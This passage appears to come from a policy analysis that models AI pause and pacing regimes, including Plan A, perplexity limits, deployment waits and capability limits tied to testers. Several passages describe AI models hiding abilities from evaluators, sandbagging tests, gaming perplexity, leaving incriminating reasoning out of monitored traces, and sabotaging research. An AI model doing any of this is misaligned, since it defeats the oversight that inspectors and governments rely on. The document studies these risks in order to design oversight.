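| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
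| The countries are equal, and a six-month lead is decisive | never |

These dates depend on assumed inputs. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up are judgments by the AI Futures Project, and Gan fitted the follower's own research speed and the diffusion rate to them. Other inputs, such as the growth of compute, are Gan's assumptions. Gan says that no evidence guides how much the countries value survival and strategic control. When Gan replaces the game's risks with the scenario's own, in which a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, cooperation can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. The finding that the follower's catch-up time shortens is more robust because it depends only on a fixed gap and growing compute.

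Gan's main example also models a shorter pause than Plan A, 36 months instead of 60, and places it at the start of the capability scale instead of near the top. After several years under a shared ceiling, the two countries would probably be close to equal in 2035, so the rows for equal countries may fit Plan A better than the 18.9-month figure.

Chip tracking would slow a cheating follower down. In Gan's model the follower runs its whole normal research programme in secret, but under Plan A it would have only the chips that inspectors had missed. If it had 1.5% of its research compute and no way to add more, it would take about 33 months to reach the halted leader under Gan's equation, whenever it started. The real time would probably be longer, because the equation lets the follower absorb the leader's methods at the same rate however few chips it has. The shrinking response time is therefore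 mainly a danger if inspectors lose track of new chips, or if a country can train secretly inside the data centres they audit.

### Testers gain time as governments lose it

A pause freezes the declared models that the inspectorate tests, but not a rival's ability to restart in secret. The table compares the testers' position with Gan's figures for the follower. As before, the testers start 0.6 powers of ten behind and gain 0.5 powers of ten a year, which is METR's speed. The last entry extends Gan's equation to the end of a five-year pause.

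| Month of the pause | Capability gap | Calendar lag | Testers' catch-up time | Follower's time to reach the halted leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 6 months | 14 months | 12 months |
| 12 | 0.1 | 13 months | 2 months | 8.6 months |
| 24 | none | none | none needed | 5.7 months |
| 60 | none | none | none needed | about 1 month |

From month 14 an inspectorate could report that it had measured every declared model, while the agreement was becoming more fragile. Its tests would help only a little against a secret project, because nobody would submit a secret model for testing. They would show governments what a rival could do once it matched the frozen models, and a declared model that suddenly scored above its certified results would be a sign of undeclared training.

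Monitoring may also compete with testing for staff and money, as audits of research compute would. In Gan's example, the monitoring needed to deter cheating doubles by month 24 and reaches about 11 times its original level by month 60, though governments may not be willing to pay for that much.

### What testers could do with the time

The 14-month catch-up depends on testers keeping METR's speed, which is uncertain at Plan A's level. If a model matches the best experts in every field, most tasks that people can finish no longer show the limits of its ability. The tasks that still do may take top experts years, and few people could write or grade them. A pause at today's level would be much easier for testers, because they could still find people who outperform the models.

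A pause would free a lot of compute. In Gan's model, a company at full speed uses half its compute for capability research. One per cent of OpenAI's estimated 1.7 million H100s is 17,000 chips. They could finish a post-training run of 10^23 FLOP, the amount the MIRI draft allows, in under two hours. With that capacity, inspectors could try hundreds of ways to draw out a model's abilities instead of a few.

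They could also use the strongest model to help test itself. Testers' AI assistants are normally released models, which are older than the models they have to test, but during a pause the assistant and the target can be the same model. AI Frontiers suggests a similar use in inspections, where a company's own AI agents, or outside ones that the inspectors trust, would search its records.

If a model writes its own tests, they may have the same blind spots it does. A loophole it overlooks when solving a task may also appear in the tasks it writes. A model that was hiding an ability could also write tests that miss it, which is a serious worry because models already consider whether they are being evaluated. Inspectors could have one developer's model write the tests and another's take them, much as Plan A has AIs from different companies and countries monitor each other. This would help less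 if the models had been trained on each other's output.

The pause would also freeze the testers' assistants, so its timing matters here too. A pause now would leave testers with assistants that cannot yet design useful evaluations, unless better prompts and tools helped. A pause in 2035 would leave them with assistants as good as the best human evaluators, which might more than make up for the difficulty of the tests. The number of assistants would also keep growing. If compute doubled every six months and testers kept the same share of it, they could run about 1,000 times as many copies after five years.

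The inspectorate may lose money and skills before the restart. Governments tend to fund testing when a new model alarms them, and once the testers caught up, they would have nearly four years with nothing new to measure. Some experienced staff would leave, and their successors would never have tested an unfamiliar model under time pressure. Inspectors could practise on the deliberately misaligned models that Plan A's researchers create, trying to find each flaw without being told what it is. This would maintain their skill at finding hidden behaviour, but would teach them less about measuring a model stronger than any they had seen.

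### How far the frontier could jump

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, an essay from the time of GPT-4, measures overhang as the training compute developers could quickly add if the rules allowed it, in powers of ten. Five years of doubling every six months would multiply the stock of chips by about 1,000, or three powers of ten. If researchers improved training methods by 1.6× a year, the slow rate for runs of a fixed size, that would add another power of ten. The total overhang would be 4.0, or 5.4 if methods improved by 3× a year.

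Lifland and colleagues note that companies could also generate training data before or during a pause and store it for later, and that people would go on making inference more efficient. Plan A would require research to be transparent, which should at least reduce the surprise at the restart. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* argues for transparency because it would show which methods are dangerous in time to stop using them. Inspectors could study methods before any developer trained a large model with them, although every developer could study them too.

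How much of an overhang turns into capability is disputed. AI Impacts describes one simple case in which developers return to where they would have been without the pause, and another in which they continue from the old level at the old speed. It expects the outcome to fall somewhere between them. A training run of 10^28 FLOP goes better if the developer did one of 10^27 a year earlier, and a pause removes that practice. AI progress also brings revenue, investment, talent and AI research tools that speed further progress, and developers would lose some of these gains during a pause.

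The blogger wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that the restart might hardly happen, because progress depends on an investment boom. A pause would probably end the boom and bring on an AI winter, leaving only the slow improvement of chips. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, considers the risk of a very long halt low, because people would not forget about a technology that valuable. Plan A's pause should be less vulnerable to a collapse in investment than most, since companies would still be selling models that do most of the economy's work. But this also limits the jump at the restart, because a developer that moved all those chips to training would have to cut off its customers.

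Gan's equations give an intermediate case, in which the frontier restarts from the frozen level but moves much faster because compute has accumulated. Without a pause, the leader takes 18 months to go from 0 to 1 on the capability scale. After a 36-month pause it takes 3.6 months, and after 60 months the same equations give about one month. Testers would see little difference between a one-month rise and a jump, since METR needs at least one to two weeks to test a single model.

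### Sudden and phased restarts

After five years, testers who kept METR's speed could measure models 1.9 powers of ten stronger than the frozen frontier. The next table assumes an overhang of 4.0 and shows the position one year after training resumes. In the first three rows, the frontier also advances at its old speed of 1.2 a year.

| How training restarts | Capability gap | Calendar lag | Catch-up time |
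|---|---|---|---|
| Developers use the whole overhang at once | 2.8 | 12 months | none, the gap is widening |
| Developers use half of it at once | 0.8 | 8 months | none, the gap is widening |
| Progress resumes without a jump | none | none | none needed for another 1.7 years |
| A ceiling rises by 0.5 a year | none | none | none needed |

The testers' head start is the least reliable estimate here, because no model would exist on which to try the hardest tests. If those tests turned out to be useless, the testers would be level with the frontier at the restart. Even if progress resumed without speeding up, the gap would then reach 0.7 within a year, wider than before the pause. Five years of work would have given the testers good measurements of the old models but no lasting improvement in their lag.

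AI Impacts recommends planning the end of a limit in advance, with a ceiling that rises gradually or safety tests for each training run. Otherwise a limit may end abruptly when it expires, a court strikes it down, or a rival's progress alarms a government. Under a ceiling that rose by 0.5 a year, developers would need eight years to use an overhang of 4.0, and the overhang would keep growing. A rise of 1.0 a year would halve that time and use up the testers' head start in just under four years. A phased restart can keep testers from falling behind, but the larger the overhang, the harder it will be for governments to hold developers to the schedule.

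Waiting periods could slow the move to each new model without stopping training. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a company test each new version of a model for a fixed number of days before using it internally for anything else. The wait might start at 10 days and rise to 90. The proposal would let training of the next version continue, partly because blocking it would add to the overhang. After a long pause, this would give testers time with each model, but the next one could be far stronger by the time they finished.

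Under Plan A, governments would give the AIs the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons in around 2040, once researchers are confident that the AIs are aligned. The AIs would begin an intelligence explosion soon afterwards. Astral Codex Ten says that the early date is for the sake of the story, and that people should wait until 2100 if the AIs need that long to be sure. No inspectorate working at METR's speed could keep up with an intelligence explosion, so Plan A's restart depends on alignment research having succeeded beforehand rather than on human testers.

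### Checking for no training or for limited training

Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes two ways of checking what data centres do. Inference-only verification checks that chips run only permitted models. Inspectors might recompute a random sample of a data centre's answers to confirm that a permitted model produced them, or use zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a computation was correct without revealing its contents. Training verification, which Lui considers more technically demanding, checks that training stays within agreed limits, such as a maximum number of FLOP.

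Inference-only use is easier to verify because chips training a model together must exchange much more data than chips running one. In MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, experiments on AI chips showed that limiting the bandwidth between chips can separate the two uses. An inspector could then check the cables and the volume of traffic without reading a company's data.

The Plan A agreement would first stop all new training, according to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*. It would start with inference-only verification and add verified training later. Neither kind of verification is ready, and Astral Codex Ten estimates that the technology would take one to two years to prepare. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), who writes as a non-expert, expects that a treaty to pause training today would mean shutting data centres down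 and relying on inspectors and satellites until better tools allowed the centres to reopen.

A strict inference-only rule would also stop testers from post-training a model to draw out its full ability, and safety researchers from creating misaligned models to study. A small exempt facility would solve this, but the other country would need a way to check what the facility trained. An inspectorate would therefore need some training verification even during the pause if it wanted to do more than run the frozen models as they are.

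*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that a model's total training FLOP, or the split between training and inference, reveals too little to rule out covert development. To verify limited training, inspectors would also need to see code and data, as they would under a cap on research compute.

A phased restart permits some training and forbids the rest, so it depends on more intrusive checking than a complete pause does. Lui thinks inference-only verification is useful but warns against putting most technical and political effort into it. If it were the only method ready in 2040, the two governments could verify a complete pause but not a gradual restart. They would have to choose between extending the pause and letting training resume with no reliable check on its size.

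## Limits tied to capability or to the readiness of testers

If inspectors cannot check how large a training run was, governments could limit what the finished model can do, or how soon its developer may use it. In November 2026, OpenAI's Pachocki proposed common limits that would hold developers at a set level of perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that month that developers wait before using a new model to help build its successor.

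### A limit on how well a model predicts text

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate log-perplexity, which is another name for pre-training loss. Give the model a text it has not seen, note the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results. In Raschka's example sentence, "I really like chocolate", the model has three tokens to predict after "I". If it gives "really" and "like" a probability of 0.5 each and "chocolate" 0.25, its log-perplexity is

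(0.693 + 0.693 + 1.386) / 3 = 0.924.

A better model that also gives "chocolate" a probability of 0.5 scores 0.693. Perplexity is e raised to this score, so it is about 2.5 for the first model and 2.0 for the second. The second model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that the intelligence of AI models comes mainly from training them to predict a very large body of text, so progress in prediction is the thing to track. As a first step, he published OpenAI's own figures. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a blog post, notes that prediction scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, except for the larger GPT-4.5. Scores began to improve again with GPT-5.3 and were much better by GPT-6.2, and a model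 that OpenAI has not released scores better still. Ord suspects that this pattern is an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that it used only a small amount of unseen text.

Pachocki extrapolates the curve and expects new transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7 (quoted in full in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He does not know what those capabilities will be and thinks developers may not be testing for them. He also expects today's methods of auditing models to work less well in that range. He proposes that developers agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and stay behind it until they reach a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to monitoring a model's written reasoning. OpenAI staff said afterwards that this was not yet a specific proposal.

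With a perplexity limit, an inspectorate's testers would not need to write harder tasks as models improve, because no model predicts text perfectly. They would need only fresh text and the base model, before any post-training. The limit would also cover better pre-training methods, which a compute cap misses, because a method that lowers the loss brings a developer closer to the limit just as a larger run does.

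### The difficulties with perplexity

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that Pachocki names. Perplexity scores are hard to compare between developers, and they are not tied to evaluations that anyone could act on. They also leave out advances made outside pre-training. Finally, nobody knows the floor, the lowest score that a perfect predictor could reach.

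The first concerns units. Log-perplexity is an average per token, and developers split text into tokens differently. Suppose the negative logarithms for a passage add up to 690. A developer that splits the passage into 1,000 tokens scores 0.69, while one that splits it into 1,200 scores 0.575, even if their predictions are equally good. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so Anthropic would reach an unadjusted limit sooner. Regulators could divide by the length of the text instead, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily build a shared dataset for all developers.

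The second and fourth make it hard to decide where the limit should be. A score of 0.69 does not show whether a model can break into a network. Larsen and colleagues are not very concerned, because they think developers should slow down now regardless of the score. An inspectorate would still need its task tests to tell governments what a model at the limit could do.

The third matters most for capability lag. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much models gain from everything except better prediction. He fitted Epoch AI's capability index for 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, to the base model's log-perplexity and the release date. At the same perplexity, the index rose by 6.9 points a year, against 13.3 points for the strongest open-weight models overall. Progress at fixed perplexity was 52% as fast (95%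 interval 35% to 75%). The result hardly changed when he measured perplexity on web pages instead of code.

If that share applied to the frontier's speed of 1.2 powers of ten a year, holding perplexity at today's level would slow the frontier to 0.62 powers of ten a year. Testers at METR's speed of 0.5 would still fall slowly behind. At the low end of the interval, they would gain on the frontier, but closing a gap of 0.6 would take about seven and a half years.

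Ivanov is not sure that the result applies to closed models. It may be too high, because open-weight developers could learn from closed models that kept improving, whereas a universal limit would hold back closed models too. It may also be too low, because developers who could no longer improve pre-training would put more staff and chips into post-training. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that post-training alone could turn today's base models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then most likely build still smarter systems under the limit.

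They add that developers could game the measure. A model that never outputs the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. A subtler version would be harder to spot. If a developer trained a model to give the correct token a tenth of its proper probability on 5% of tokens, log-perplexity would rise by

0.05 × ln(10) = 0.115.

That is four times the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. Auditors could read the training code and data, and could briefly train the model further to recover what the developer had hidden. But they might struggle to define gaming if a company changed its tokens or trained for something other than predicting the next token.

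The other main criticism is that the proposal would allow an overhang, or build-up of unused methods, as would any limit that leaves research unrestricted. Larsen and colleagues would favour the proposal much more if it also restricted this build-up. They still support it, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance. Pachocki does not say in his post who that would be.

### Waiting before a model helps to build the next

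A deployment lag restricts a model's use but not its training. elifland and romeo, who write for the AI Futures Project, describe two forms. A company might do AI research only with models at least a certain number of months old, or only with models no more capable than those it had that many months ago. A freeze is a related rule that bars any model above a fixed capability level from doing AI research.

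Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable" but wants legislation that includes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to improve the next generation of models. According to the details quoted in Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the limit would impose a wait on a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities". The wait would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself as an experiment.

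Häggström considers a 14-day wait for each AI generation hopelessly short. If AI needed six more generations to get beyond its developers' control, 14-day waits would add 84 days in total, and 90-day waits would add 540, or about a year and a half.

A wait slows the frontier more when the newest model helps researchers much more than the one before. METR attributes about 80% of the past year's doubling in Anthropic's pace to AI, whereas Tadepalli's argument implies about 44%. If AI's contribution grew steadily over that year, a company using older models would work at the pace those models allowed when they were new.

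| Wait before use in AI research | Slowdown if AI explains 80% | Slowdown if AI explains 44% |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2% | 1% |
| 60 days | 9% | 5% |
| 90 days | 13% | 7% |
| Nine months | 34% | 20% |

A 90-day wait, with the larger effect, would slow the frontier from 1.2 to about 1.05 powers of ten a year, still twice the testers' speed. The slowdown would grow if each new model sped up research by more than the last, which is the danger Amodei wants to prevent.

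A wait doesn't directly limit algorithmic progress, post-training or inference scaling, though it slows the first two by keeping the best AI assistant from researchers. A company could also use inference scaling to get around the wait. The frontier advances by about 0.3 powers of ten in 90 days. At the rate given earlier, where ten times more run-time computation is worth 0.67 powers of ten, a company could make up for that by using about 2.8 times as much computation on each task with its older model. Making up for a nine-month lag would take about 22 times as much. A cap on research compute would make this substitution harder, which is one reason to combine a cap with a wait.

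According to elifland and romeo, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger prefers blocking internal deployment to moving compute away from research, mostly as part of a regime based on risk assessments. In such a regime, an assessor could keep a model out of the company's own research until the developer had shown that using it there was safe. A compute cap, by contrast, applies equally to safe and dangerous models. Lifland and colleagues add that restricting internal use postpones the point at which an AI could sabotage research or align the next model to itself.

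elifland and romeo rate the two policies as close because they expect a cap to slow progress immediately and a lag to bring longer-term and structural benefits. They would push for whichever proves much easier to get adopted.

Enforcing these limits requires the same audits of a company's chips as enforcing a compute cap. Lifland points out that auditors would also have to confirm that no internal job runs a restricted model, and that staff are not doing AI research through the company's public service or a competitor's. A rule based on a model's age needs only a date to identify the restricted models. A rule using Amodei's phrase "significantly greater capabilities" would require comparing models' abilities, and a developer could present a strong new model as a minor update.

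### Whether 60 to 90 days is enough for testing

If inspectors receive a model on the first day of a waiting period, they have a fixed time to test it. Whether that is long enough depends on what they want to find out. The times below come from testing and studies in 2025 and 2026, except the second, which is an estimate.

| Work | Time taken | Would it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon of one model, using existing tasks | at least one to two weeks | in 14 days, barely |
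| Human timings for 50 new 32-hour tasks | about a month with 20 contractors | in 60 days |
| METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic | 11 weeks | in 90 days |
| Study of whether AI helps novices make biological weapons | months | probably not in 90 days |
| New version of METR's task suite | about ten months | no |

Sixty to ninety days would therefore be enough to run existing tests carefully and investigate a few surprising results, but not to build a new test suite for a model that passed everything in the old one. Inspectors would have to write the new tests before the model arrived.

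The waits would also overlap. METR added eight models to its chart in 13 weeks, or about one every 11 days. If each model had a 90-day wait, a team working at that rate would have about eight under test at once and could still spend only about 11 days of its time on each. A longer wait gives slow studies time to finish but doesn't add testers. If the rule covered only models that advanced the frontier, and three of the eight did, the team could spend about 30 days on each.

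Amodei's wait covers only use in AI research, so a company could sell a model to the public while inspectors were still testing it. If they found on day 60 that it could help someone build a weapon, customers could have had it for two months. For such dangers, testers need what elifland and romeo call a uniform lag, a wait that also covers external release.

### Letting the testers set the pace

*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht 2026) describes pacing as choosing how fast AI development proceeds, faster when institutions can cope and slower when they cannot. It adds that nobody has settled how to do this. One way would be to bar new models more capable than inspectors can reliably measure. At METR's speed, testers would reach today's frontier in about 14 months, as they would under a full stop. The frontier would then advance at the testers' pace, about 3× a year in effective compute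 instead of 16×.

The table shows the position one year after each limit begins. It uses the larger slowdown for the waits, and in the last row it assumes that existing models do not improve.

| Limit | Frontier speed | Capability gap | Calendar lag | Catch-up time from then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 1.3 | 13 months | none, the gap is widening |
| Perplexity held at today's level | 0.62 | 0.7 | 13 months | none, the gap is widening |
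| 90-day wait | 1.05 | 1.15 | 13 months | none, the gap is widening |
| Nine-month lag | 0.8 | 0.9 | 13 months | none, the gap is widening |
| No model beyond what testers can measure | 0 until they catch up, then 0.5 | 0.1 | 13 months | 2 months |

The last rule closes the gap whatever drives the frontier's progress, provided that inspectors test with realistic budgets. It would also give developers a reason to pay for better testing. If more money doubled the inspectors' speed, the frontier could move twice as fast, and developers could sell their next models sooner. Governments would have to collect the money through a common fund, so that no developer paid its own inspectors.

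Pachocki's milestone would work differently because it depends on monitoring rather than on harder tasks. Newer models are harder to monitor, so the milestone is moving further away. OpenAI reports, for example, that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, argues that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, and that nobody is likely to find out soon. Applying the milestone honestly could then make a temporary limit indefinite, and developers would press for a looser reading.

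Anthropic has already made a small decision of this kind on its own. It postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It moved staff to security and monitoring, fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. But Anthropic sets the standard and judges whether it has met it. An inspectorate would take over both tasks, and member governments could then abuse this by delaying tests of a rival country's models.

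A limit tied to testing is weak mainly because it depends on the measurements that are lagging. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tries to measure the length of the tasks Astra can do without writing out its reasoning. Astra does so well on the existing tests that the answer depends on the method. One calculation gives 150 minutes. Adding made-up longer tasks lowers the estimate to about 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour. Leaving out the tests that no longer discriminate gives 9.2 minutes, which is probably an underestimate. If the law set a limit of 30 minutes, Astra would break it by the first estimate and comply by the other two.

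Regulators could apply the limit to the upper end of the interval. Astra would then fail the 30-minute limit on the second method too, because the interval extends to an hour. A model that passed every task would have no upper end, so its developer could not get approval until someone had written harder tests. The burden of poor measurement would fall on the developer, who could help improve it.

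That rule does not deal with deliberately low scores. Developers now advertise high scores, but under a capability limit they would benefit from low ones. At a permitted speed of 0.5 powers of ten a year, a developer that hid 0.5 would gain a full year over an honest competitor. It could do this by training the model to fail certain tasks, or by handing it over without the tools that bring out its best performance. Models that recognise a test might also underperform without any instruction. Inspectors can counter some of this by training the model further before they test it, but they would have to do so for every model and could not be sure of finding all the hidden capability.

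A waiting period based on a model's age does not depend on a score, so governments could apply it to every new model alongside the capability limit. A developer that fooled the inspectors would still have to wait the 90 days, and the inspectors could use that time to look for what it had hidden.
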